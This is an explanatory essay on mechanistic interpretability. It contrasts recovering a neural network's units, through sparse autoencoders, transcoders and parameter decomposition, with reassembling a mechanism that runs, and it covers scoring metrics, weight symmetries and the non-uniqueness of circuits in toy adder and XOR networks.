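# Recovering the Parts of a Neural Network and Recovering a Mechanism That Runs

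## What it means to recover parts, and what it means to recover a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting computation, which is encoded in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Much of the field therefore works by reverse engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing whether the descriptions are right.

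Such work can succeed in two ways. It can find the units that the network really computes with, or it can produce something that people can assemble and run to reproduce the network's behavior. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, and two networks that each fit on one line show why.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The weights are the network's parameters and stay fixed after training. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations and change with every input. A neuron is one position in a layer and holds one activation at a time.

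Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, called the residual stream, and two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each position separately: they multiply by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply by another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L, leaving out a normalisation step, as a plain sum:

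h(L) = h(0) + everything the heads and MLPs in layers 1 to L have added,

where h(0) is the vector that encodes the input token. This additive form makes it natural to ask what each component contributed.

Neurons and attention heads are poor units of analysis, even though designers built them into the network. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers have therefore turned to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, in practice usually a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and affects the model's behaviour when someone changes it. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, so a feature need not correspond to any single neuron.

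The usual explanation for this mismatch is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and methods built on it can return readable features even where there is no superposition.

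A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one task, such as working out which person in a sentence received something. Ablation means replacing an activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to see what depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later components sometimes compensate for an ablated attention head, so the measured effect mixes the head's own contribution with the rest of the model's response to the ablation.

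### Three ways of looking for units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the target model, meaning the trained network they want to explain. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies z by a learned dictionary D, so that Dz comes close to h. In the standard version, training minimises

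‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, with λ setting the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is a latent: it has a direction that it writes and a set of inputs that activate it, and researchers usually name it by looking through those inputs. An SAE rebuilds the activations at its location and contains no account of the step from there to the next layer. For Sharkey and colleagues this is a basic limitation, because directions in activation space interact with a network's mechanisms but are "not the mechanisms themselves".

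A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, most often for an MLP, so it can stand in for the layer when the model runs. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent can write to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing some of a target model's layers with learned substitutes like these gives a replacement model. A CLT replaces every MLP and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Because it maps inputs to outputs, a transcoder comes closer than an SAE to describing a computation, though that computation is its own and not the original layer's. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that such a substitute is hard to relate to the weights that perform the original computation. This makes it hard to edit those weights predictably, or to anticipate how the original model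 will behave on unfamiliar data.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed writing all of a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, most of which can be ablated on any given input without changing the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the pieces add up to the original weights, each input needs as few of them as possible, and each piece is simple. Bushnaq and colleagues use a version that splits every weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. There can be more of these than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

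Bushnaq and colleagues also add a stricter requirement. On a given input, any subset of the pieces that includes the necessary ones must still give the right output. This rules out, for example, two invented pieces, P and −P, that cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unneeded pieces at once would miss them, but removing only one alters the network. The researchers therefore search for the combinations of ablations that do the most damage and train against those. They argue that pieces that pass are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, though they concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

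### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

The word "mechanism" has its own literature, mostly about biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited characterisations, and adds that philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions. The definition is more a description of good practice than a strict test of what counts as a mechanism.

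Machamer and colleagues write that an explanation has to contain entities, activities and their organisation. When one nerve cell signals to another, the transmitter molecules and the receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation includes how close the two cells are and the order in which the steps happen. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, in their view, the continuity lies in the arrows, and a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation however well one knows A, B and C.

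Their main case, the discovery of how cells build proteins, contains a failure of each kind. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that correctly showed the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids and the site where the protein forms. But it had no step that put the amino acids in order, and it left out the nucleic acids, so even its list of parts was incomplete. James Watson's diagram of 1954 did have an ordering step, in which the bases of RNA formed holes of different shapes and each hole admitted a particular amino acid. This account was complete from beginning to end and would have produced a protein with its amino acids in order, but it was wrong. The RNA of ribosomes, which hold most of a cell's RNA, proved too similar across species to provide the different holes that different proteins would need.

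For a neural network, the entities are the units, the activities are what each unit does with its inputs, and the organisation is which unit feeds which and how their values combine. A labelled dictionary of ten thousand latents is a list of parts, and it describes a mechanism only once someone adds the organisation. Hu and colleagues similarly separate the roles of components from the way those roles depend on one another, and give an example from mice. Neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex show activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered its pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Comparing the two interventions revealed a fact about organisation, that the two sides were partly redundant and could restore each other.

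### Two networks that add

Take two networks that add a pair of numbers, x1 and x2. Each has two hidden units, h1 and h2, between its input and its output y.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | x1 + x2 |
| h2 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
| y | h1 + h2 | h1 |
| Values of h1, h2 and y when x1 = 3, x2 = 5 | 3, 5, 8 | 8, −2, 8 |
| y after setting h2 to zero | 3 | 8 |

A and B give the same output on every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Their internal computations still differ. Setting h2 to zero changes A's answer from 8 to 3 but leaves B's at 8, because B computes a difference that nothing downstream uses. Their h1 activations aren't interchangeable, since copying A's value of 3 into B changes B's answer from 8 to 3. Someone who used B to explain A would predict A's outputs perfectly but be wrong about what happens when a part breaks.

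B is one of infinitely many networks that compute the same function as A. A can be written as y = wWx, where W holds the weights into the hidden units and w the weights out of them. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W with MW and w with wM⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. B is the case where M has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this freedom in deep linear networks, and shows that a two-layer network can drift continuously from one internal arrangement to another while its output stays the same. The arrangements also differ in their sensitivity to noise. Independent noise of variance s² on each hidden unit gives A's output a variance of 2s², since both units feed it, but gives B's output a variance of only s².

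The objection that B is merely A in different coordinates has some force for a purely linear network. B's hidden layer still contains x1, as (h1 + h2)/2, and a trained classifier could read it without error, even though B's output depends on x1 only through the sum. If any direction can count as a unit, every intervention on A can be translated into one on B. The objection is weaker when something acts on each hidden unit separately, as the noise does. Barez and colleagues draw this distinction within the transformer. In an MLP's hidden layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons special, whereas no operation in the residual stream favors one set of axes over another. A claim to have found the units of a residual stream therefore needs more support than showing that a set of directions reproduces its contents.

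Conversely, an investigator might know A's hidden units exactly, having confirmed on every input that h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, but not know how the network combines them. Then y = h1 + h2 and y = h1 − h2 are both possible. On the inputs 3 and 5 they give 8 and −2, but the hidden units are the same in both cases, so studying them for longer will not help. An ablation that records only whether the output changes will not help either, because setting h2 to zero changes the output in both cases. Recording the direction of the change does settle the question, because the output falls by 5 if the network adds and rises by 5 if it subtracts.

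In practice, investigators have all the target model's weights but can still lack the arrows between the units they recover, because the weights connect neurons and heads, and the recovered units are usually something else, such as latents. Working out how one latent affects another through those weights takes a separate analysis, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as often laborious, computationally intensive or dependent on the dataset.

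### Four possible outcomes

Unit recovery means finding the units the target model computes with, matched one to one. Reassembly means connecting the recovered parts and running them in place of all or part of the target model. A reassembly that gives the same outputs has behavioural faithfulness, and if it produces them by the same internal computation, it also has mechanistic faithfulness. Both kinds of success come in degrees, and each has its own scores. A reassembly may still take activations from the target model as it runs. A run that takes none is called standalone.

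Treating each as a plain yes or no gives four outcomes, here with network A as the target:

| Outcome | Proposed units | Proposed combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and reassembly | x1 and x2 | h1 + h2 | Right output, and right predictions under ablation |
| Units only | x1 and x2 | unknown, or h1 − h2 | Right parts that do not run, or run wrongly |
| Reassembly only | x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | h1 | Right output, wrong predictions under ablation |
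| Neither | x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | h2 | Wrong parts and wrong output |

Someone who has recovered only the units can say what information A holds at its hidden layer, and could perhaps watch for a particular value there, but cannot say what A will do with it. The reassembly alone provides a working stand-in for A but no reliable guide to repairing or editing it. Even a failure to recover either can go unnoticed for a while. The account in the last row computes x1 − x2, which is the correct sum whenever x2 is zero, so it would pass every test in a set made up of such inputs.

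## How recovered parts and reassembled mechanisms are scored

Networks A and B have two hidden units each, so readers can compare them by eye, but comparing dictionaries of thousands of latents requires numerical scores. Scores for unit recovery compare the learned directions with the true features or, if those are unknown, with the directions from another training run. Reassembly is scored by running the recovered parts and comparing their output with the target model's.

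### Comparing learned directions with known features

Experimenters know the true features f₁, …, f_N when they have generated the activations themselves. To measure how close a dictionary's directions d₁, …, d_L come to them, they use cosine similarity:

cos(f, d) = f·d / (‖f‖ ‖d‖).

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give each true feature the cosine of its nearest latent,

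recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

and look at how many features exceed 0.8. The cutoff matters. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a cutoff of 0.7 would credit this one latent with finding both.

One-to-one matching removes the double credit. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

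MCC = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M, with n = min(N, L).

M is a pairing that uses each feature and each latent at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Taking absolute values makes a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction count as a perfect match, even though such a latent could never write the true feature in most SAEs, which allow only non-negative activations.

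A more serious problem with dividing by the smaller of N and L is that MCC then leaves out any surplus features or latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) recommends testing dictionaries of 4,096 latents on 16,384 synthetic features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, though the number of features is unknown. A dictionary could score a perfect 1 on that test even if 12,288 features had no latent. When there are more latents than features, the surplus latents are left out instead.

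For surplus and duplicate latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use feature uniqueness. They find the feature i*(j) that best matches each latent j, count how many different features turn up, and divide by the number of latents:

uniqueness = |{i*(1), …, i*(L)}| / L.

If all ten latents in a dictionary track the same feature, uniqueness is 0.1. Uniqueness doesn't measure how closely latents match features, so latents that point in nearly random directions can score well if their nearest features differ. It also can't exceed N/L, the number of features divided by the number of latents, so a dictionary with more latents than features scores below 1 even if it has found every feature.

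None of these formulas depends on when a latent is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. A latent with exactly the right direction can still score poorly on both if its encoder activates it at the wrong times.

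### Agreement between training runs

For a real language model there is no list of true features to match against. Researchers instead train the same kind of SAE several times from different random starting weights, called seeds, and compare the results. Song and colleagues apply the MCC formula to two learned dictionaries in place of a learned one and a true one. For K runs, Barez and colleagues average an agreement score over all ordered pairs:

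stability = (1 / K(K − 1)) · Σ agreement(run i, run j), over all i ≠ j.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count shared latents instead of averaging cosines. They match the latents of the two runs once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions, and call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The matched cosines in their data fall into two clusters, one high and one low, which makes the cutoff less arbitrary. By this count, two SAEs trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents.

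Averages can hide such gaps. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries of two sizes trained on the same network. In the deeper layers, the average highest cosine was about 0.90, but only 55–65% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average highest cosine alongside the share of latents above 0.7 and the stricter shared count, so readers can see such a gap.

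Agreement between runs is some evidence, but not proof, that they recovered the true features. Song and colleagues found that agreement closely followed recovery of the true features in a small synthetic test, with 16 features in 8 dimensions. But runs with the same data and training objective can agree perfectly because they make the same mistake.

Low agreement between runs is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents appearing in only one run were easy to interpret, so each run may recover a different part of a larger set. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 between SAE seeds. Its measure of where causal effects concentrate was stable when the researchers retrained the physics network. These two results come from changing different seeds, so they don't show that an unstable dictionary gave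 stable causal findings.

### Scoring what a reassembly produces

The simplest reassembly score stays at one location in the network. If h is the target model's activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, then

explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a method that always guesses the average activation scores 0. The formula weighs errors by their size and takes no account of their effect on the output. A direction that carries 1% of the variance might decide the model's answer, and a dictionary that dropped it would still score 0.99. Nor does the score say much about the units: three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance and found 7–9% of the true features.

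Measuring the effect on behaviour means putting ĥ in the place of h, running the rest of the model and comparing its predictions. Let p(t) be the probability that the target model gives to token t as the next one, and q(t) the probability after the substitution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log[p(t) / q(t)],

is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cross-entropy loss compares q with the text itself. It is the average of −log q(t*), where t* is the token that really comes next. The target model also has a loss above zero, so the informative number is the increase. Top-1 agreement is simpler still: it is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most likely token.

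These three can disagree. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens and that the test has two contexts:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's probability for the correct token | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
| Reassembly's probability for the correct token | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Target model's cross-entropy | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Reassembly's cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
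| KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Same most likely token | yes | yes | 100% |

A reassembly can have the same average loss as the target model and always agree on the top token, yet be unsure where the target is confident and confident where the target is unsure. Only the KL divergence detects this mismatch. Top-1 agreement can also exaggerate a difference, because a tiny change flips the top token when two candidates are almost tied. The KL divergence compares the full output on the tested inputs but not the computation that produces it, so it would be zero between networks A and B.

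A raw loss is hard to judge, so many papers put it on a scale from a damaged model to the intact one:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_rebuilt) / (L_ablated − L_original).

The score depends heavily on the damaged model's loss. If the original loss were 2 and zeroing the activations raised it to 12, a rebuilt model with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million latents, inserted at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4.

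They prefer to ask how much training the loss is worth. Let L(C) be the target model's loss after it had used an amount C of computing power in training, and let C_total be the full amount. Then find the point C* on the training curve where L(C*) equals the rebuilt model's loss:

pretraining compute recovered = C* / C_total.

On this scale the same SAE scores 10%. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a small rise in loss can cancel the improvement from most of the training. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, which has a loss of 2.71, a rebuilt version with a loss of 2.72 recovers 82% of the compute and one with a loss of 2.84 recovers 27%. The score is calculated from cross-entropy and has the same limitations. A rebuilt model that scores 10% need not resemble the target model a tenth of the way through its training, because the two can reach the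 same loss through different errors. Comparing percentages across target models is also risky, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, because it assumes that the models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

### Scoring a circuit

Circuits usually concern one task, so their scores use a task-specific measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, pair each input with a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. Their measure m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two inputs' correct answers. They run the circuit C on the original input, set every component outside it to its value on the counterfactual input, and compute

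f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it reproduces the full network's difference.

Mueller and colleagues point out that "faithfulness" has covered two aims. Some researchers want the components that help performance, and others want every component with an effect, including those that make performance worse. A circuit that leaves out the harmful ones can score above 1, which is good for the first aim and bad for the second. They therefore measure f for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and compute one area for each aim. With k as the proportion of connections kept,

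CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

For CPR higher is better, and for CMD the best value is 0.

Barez and colleagues separate two causal questions in a similar way. With M as a measure of performance and S as the proposed components,

sufficiency = E[M with everything outside S ablated] / E[M of the full model],

necessity = 1 − E[M with S ablated] / E[M of the full model].

If a network has two redundant routes to an answer, either route can have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, so low necessity does not show that a component is idle. A circuit that overshoots on half the inputs and undershoots on the other half can also reach a sufficiency of 1, because the averaging comes before the division. A score such as m, which compares only two answers, would not change if the circuit made a third token more likely than both.

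### How much help a run takes

A score of 0.95 means little until one knows what produced the output. The runs below go from the most help to the least.

| Run | What the researchers supply | What still comes from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit inside the target model | The choice of components | All the weights, and recorded activations for everything outside the circuit |
| A substitute with frozen attention and error corrections | Learned replacements for the MLPs | Attention patterns and corrections recorded on the same input, and the other weights |
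| All MLP layers replaced | Learned replacements for the MLPs | The attention weights and embeddings, but no activations |
| Every decomposed weight matrix rebuilt | The pieces of each matrix | The embeddings, the nonlinear functions and the layout of the network |
| A separate program | All the code | Nothing while it runs |

Testing a circuit by running it inside the target model shows which components matter for the task. The target model still performs every computation, so someone could pass the test without knowing what any component computes.

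The second kind of run appears in Circuit Tracer, a method for drawing a graph of how latents influence one another on a single prompt. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. It also fixes the attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each of the others, at their values in the target model, so the run does not have to compute them. Error corrections take even more from the target model. For each MLP, the researcher records the gap between the original output and the substitute's output on that prompt, then adds it back. The final output then matches the target model's exactly, however poor the substitute is, so the match is no evidence of behavioural faithfulness. Researchers can instead test whether the graph predicts the effect of changing something.

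This run gets more help than a circuit in one respect, because its corrections come from the same input it is being tested on, while a circuit's substituted activations come from a different input. The table is ordered by how much of the network the researchers have replaced.

Replacing all the MLP layers without corrections makes the run standalone. The attention heads keep their weights but now work on the substitutes' outputs, so an error in the first layer can misdirect attention in the third. Scores from replacing one layer at a time don't measure how these errors accumulate.

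Bushnaq and colleagues go further and rebuild 24 weight matrices, including those in attention, from rank-one pieces. Here too, something other than the recovered pieces can improve the score. Their method keeps a remainder for each matrix, the original minus the sum of its pieces. Adding it back would restore the target model whatever the pieces were, so they leave it out of the scores that compare losses. Even without the remainder, running all the pieces at once tests only whether they add up to the original matrices, and any way of splitting a matrix into a sum would pass. The more demanding test runs only the pieces that matter for each token, but a separately trained network selects them, so its choices also affect the output.

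A separate program uses none of the target model's activations or weights, so the target model can't be producing the program's correct answers. But the program may use a different method from the model's. For example, a lookup table of the model's outputs would score perfectly on every input it contained.

### A wrong dictionary with perfect scores

Let the true features be f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), so that an activation h = (a, b) contains the first with strength a and the second with strength b, neither of them negative. Suppose that an SAE has learned three directions instead:

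d₁ = (1, 1)/√2, d₂ = (1, −1)/√2, d₃ = (−1, 1)/√2.

Its encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and turns negative results into zero, which gives

z₁ = (a + b)/√2, z₂ = max(0, a − b)/√2, z₃ = max(0, b − a)/√2.

When a is at least b, z₃ is zero and the reconstruction is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Its first coordinate is (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = a, and its second is (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2 = b. When a is less than b, the same reasoning applies with d₃. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every possible activation, so explained variance is 1, the KL divergence is 0, the loss does not change, top-1 agreement is 100%, and the rebuilt model recovers all of the pretraining compute.

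Yet each true feature lies at 45 degrees to its nearest latent, so the cosine between them and the MCC are both 0.707. Neither feature counts as found at a cutoff of 0.8, but both do at 0.7. Uniqueness is at most 2/3 because there are three latents and only two features. Two training runs that both produced this dictionary would agree perfectly.

Sparsity rules this dictionary out in some cases but not others. The total in the table below is ‖z‖₁, the quantity that a standard SAE penalizes.

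| Activation | True features: active, total | Three directions: active, total |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 2, 1.41 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1.41 |

When one feature appears alone, the true dictionary is sparser. When both appear at equal strength, the wrong dictionary uses one latent instead of two, and its total activation is also lower. If the features always occur together at equal strength, the wrong dictionary is therefore sparser on every input and still reconstructs each one exactly, so training that rewards reconstruction and sparsity will favor it. If they instead occur together at equal strength on a share p of inputs and one at a time on the rest, the true dictionary uses 1 + p latents on average and the wrong one uses 2 − p, so the wrong one is still sparser on average when p exceeds one half.

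Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which sparse codes determine the dictionary. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different k-sparse codes produce the same activation. If two dictionaries of the same size meet this condition, and both reproduce the same sufficiently varied set of activations exactly from k-sparse codes, they must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their entries. The three-direction dictionary fails the condition even at k = 1 because d₃ is −d₂, so a code of 1 on d₂ and a code of −1 on d₃ give the same activation. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs on language models do not achieve, as the 10% score for GPT-4 indicates.

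If two features always occur together at equal strength, the activations all lie on one line, so they can't be used to determine whether the real features are the pair or the single direction (1, 1)/√2. Examining the rest of the network might help. If a later layer uses a in one calculation and b in another, reducing a alone will change the first calculation but not the second, and someone who knew only d₁ would have no reason to expect that.

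## Proofs and exhaustive searches on whether behaviour determines the parts

Networks A and B add the same two numbers through different hidden units, so a network's outputs do not always determine its parts. The range of parts that could produce the same outputs depends on the kind of network. Some of this variation follows exact rules, and in very small networks researchers have measured it by listing every possible circuit.

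### Changes to the weights that leave the output alone

A network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂σ(W₁x + b), where σ is a nonlinear function. ReLU is the σ that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change to the weights | Why y stays the same | What happens to the units |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons, each with its own weights | The next layer adds the same terms in a different order | New numbering |
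| Multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by c > 0, and divide its output weights by c | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) | New scale, but active on the same inputs and with the same effect |
| Put an invertible matrix M between two linear maps, and M⁻¹ after it | W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁ | New contents at each position |

Reordering only relabels the units. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, and one-to-one matching treats them all as the same.

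Rescaling also leaves each neuron's role intact, but it affects directions that span several neurons. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the second neuron's activation becomes three times as large, they become (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8. An SAE's squared error would also weight mistakes on that neuron nine times as heavily. Two networks with the same outputs and the same neurons can therefore give different dictionaries and cosine scores.

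The change of basis that turns A into B does alter the units, if a unit means one position in a layer. Attention heads in their basic form can undergo the same kind of change. A head decides how much one token draws on another by computing (W_Q x)·(W_K x′), and replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every such score unchanged. A single entry of W_Q x therefore has no fixed meaning, but the product W_QᵀW_K does, so an account in terms of the product still holds after the change.

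A nonlinear function removes most of this freedom. M can pass through a layer of ReLUs unchanged only if it does nothing more than reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. In some networks, a good deal about the neurons can then be learned from behaviour. With a single input x, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) and has output weight w puts a bend in the graph of y at x = −b/a, where the slope changes by w|a|. If no two neurons bend the graph at the same place, someone who could see y at every x could count the neurons' bends and locate each one.

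Even then, the graph does not show on which side of the bend a neuron is active:

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) = 1 + ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(2 − x).

Both sides are 0 up to x = 1, rise to 1 at x = 2 and stay there. At x = 3 the neurons on the left output 2 and 1, while those on the right both output 0, so no reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. The two pairs consist of different units but behave the same on every input. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the objection that B is only A in other coordinates is weaker here.

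### Many circuits in one network

All of these cases compare networks with different weights, but an investigator usually has the weights of the network being studied. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found that even with the weights, the field's usual criteria do not guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. They tested small networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. According to *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, which builds on their work, the main finding was that several circuits in one network all implement the same mapping from inputs to outputs.

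An explanation in this setting consists of where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it is, and either can be ambiguous. For example, a circuit for XOR (exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) might have a hidden neuron that is high when at least one input is 1 and low otherwise. The neuron computes OR if high means true and NOR if low means true, and switching between these readings also changes the name of the gate after it. A circuit with k hidden neurons has 2ᵏ such readings, which differ only in naming, so a raw count of surviving explanations can exaggerate the ambiguity.

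Ambiguity about the place is harder to dismiss. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. With ⊕ for XOR, its six components are

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The network combines all six components with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x2. Of the 64 subsets of the components, 16 give the right output on all four inputs. Five of those 16 contain no smaller subset that works: v1 alone, and the four pairs that join v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. One account is therefore that the network copies x2, and another is that it computes x1 and x1 ⊕ x2 and combines them, which cancels x1. Both accounts refer to real components and predict every output.

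Researchers often break such ties by choosing the smallest circuit, which here would be v1 alone. If v1 were the whole mechanism, setting v3 to zero would change nothing, but it flips the output whenever x1 is 1. Setting any one of v1 to v5 to zero changes the output on some input. Only a circuit that contains all five predicts these ablations correctly, and it is one of the largest of the 16.

Trained networks also have spare capacity, so duplicates such as v2 and v3 can arise outside contrived examples. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability* varied the architecture and training of small Boolean networks and found significantly more equivalent circuits when the hidden layers were wider. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Simplifying the task left a network with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. The experiments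 covered only small multi-layer perceptrons, so they don't show how common equivalent circuits are in language models, but the effect of width gives little reason to expect larger networks to avoid the problem.

### What interventions ruled out in a trained XOR network

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong, including the fourth, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes one such search through several rounds of tests. The researchers trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each on XOR. Its neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The network has ten connections, so there are at most 1,024 ways to keep or cut them, and a computer can try them all.

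Several sets of neurons gave perfect accuracy on the four inputs, and many were not subsets of one another. Most sets also worked with more than one choice of connections, so to keep the comparison manageable, the researchers first took the version of each set with the most connections.

Further tests of the outputs did not settle the matter. The researchers added noise to the inputs, then scaled them up, for instance from (0, 1) to (0, 10), but could not clearly distinguish the two leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44. When they trained the original network without noise, the candidates differed more, but the rankings conflicted, as number 44 handled noise better than number 47 but did worse on the scaled inputs. Some circuits even outperformed the full network under noise, which is a poor sign for circuits meant to explain that network.

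Next they changed activations inside the network. When they altered neurons shared by the circuit and the full network, within the usual range of values, candidate 34 matched the full network's response slightly more closely than candidate 44. Extreme values didn't help distinguish the candidates because most of them passed, probably because tanh levels off and every circuit reaches the same flat region. Altering neurons outside the circuit had little effect within the usual range, but every candidate failed when those neurons were set to extreme values.

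The clearest separation came from swapping activations between two runs, a clean one and a corrupted one:

| Test | Swap | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean values into the circuit, in a corrupted run | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted values into the circuit, in a clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Clean values into everything else, in a corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
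| Independence | Corrupted values into everything else, in a clean run | The clean output survives |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only number 34 had the top score for completeness, and it also had the top score for independence. As in the toy network, the tests that changed what lay outside the proposed circuit were the informative ones. Changing only the circuit's own neurons had given number 34 only a slight lead over number 44.

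However, the interventions did not narrow the explanations to one. Versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different connections all had the same scores. The tests work on activations, and the researchers suggest that telling these versions apart may require methods that work on the weights. Their result also comes from a single trained network, and they call their comparison with the network trained without noise suggestive rather than conclusive.

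### What a proof about a circuit covers

However many tests a circuit passes, they cover a finite list of inputs. Hadad and colleagues replace the list with continuous regions. They choose some inputs xⱼ, a radius ε and a tolerance δ, and call a circuit C input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of some xⱼ.

Here f_G is the full network, and f_C is the circuit with all other components held at fixed values. To prove the inequality, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and run a verifier on the combined network. A verifier is a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs.

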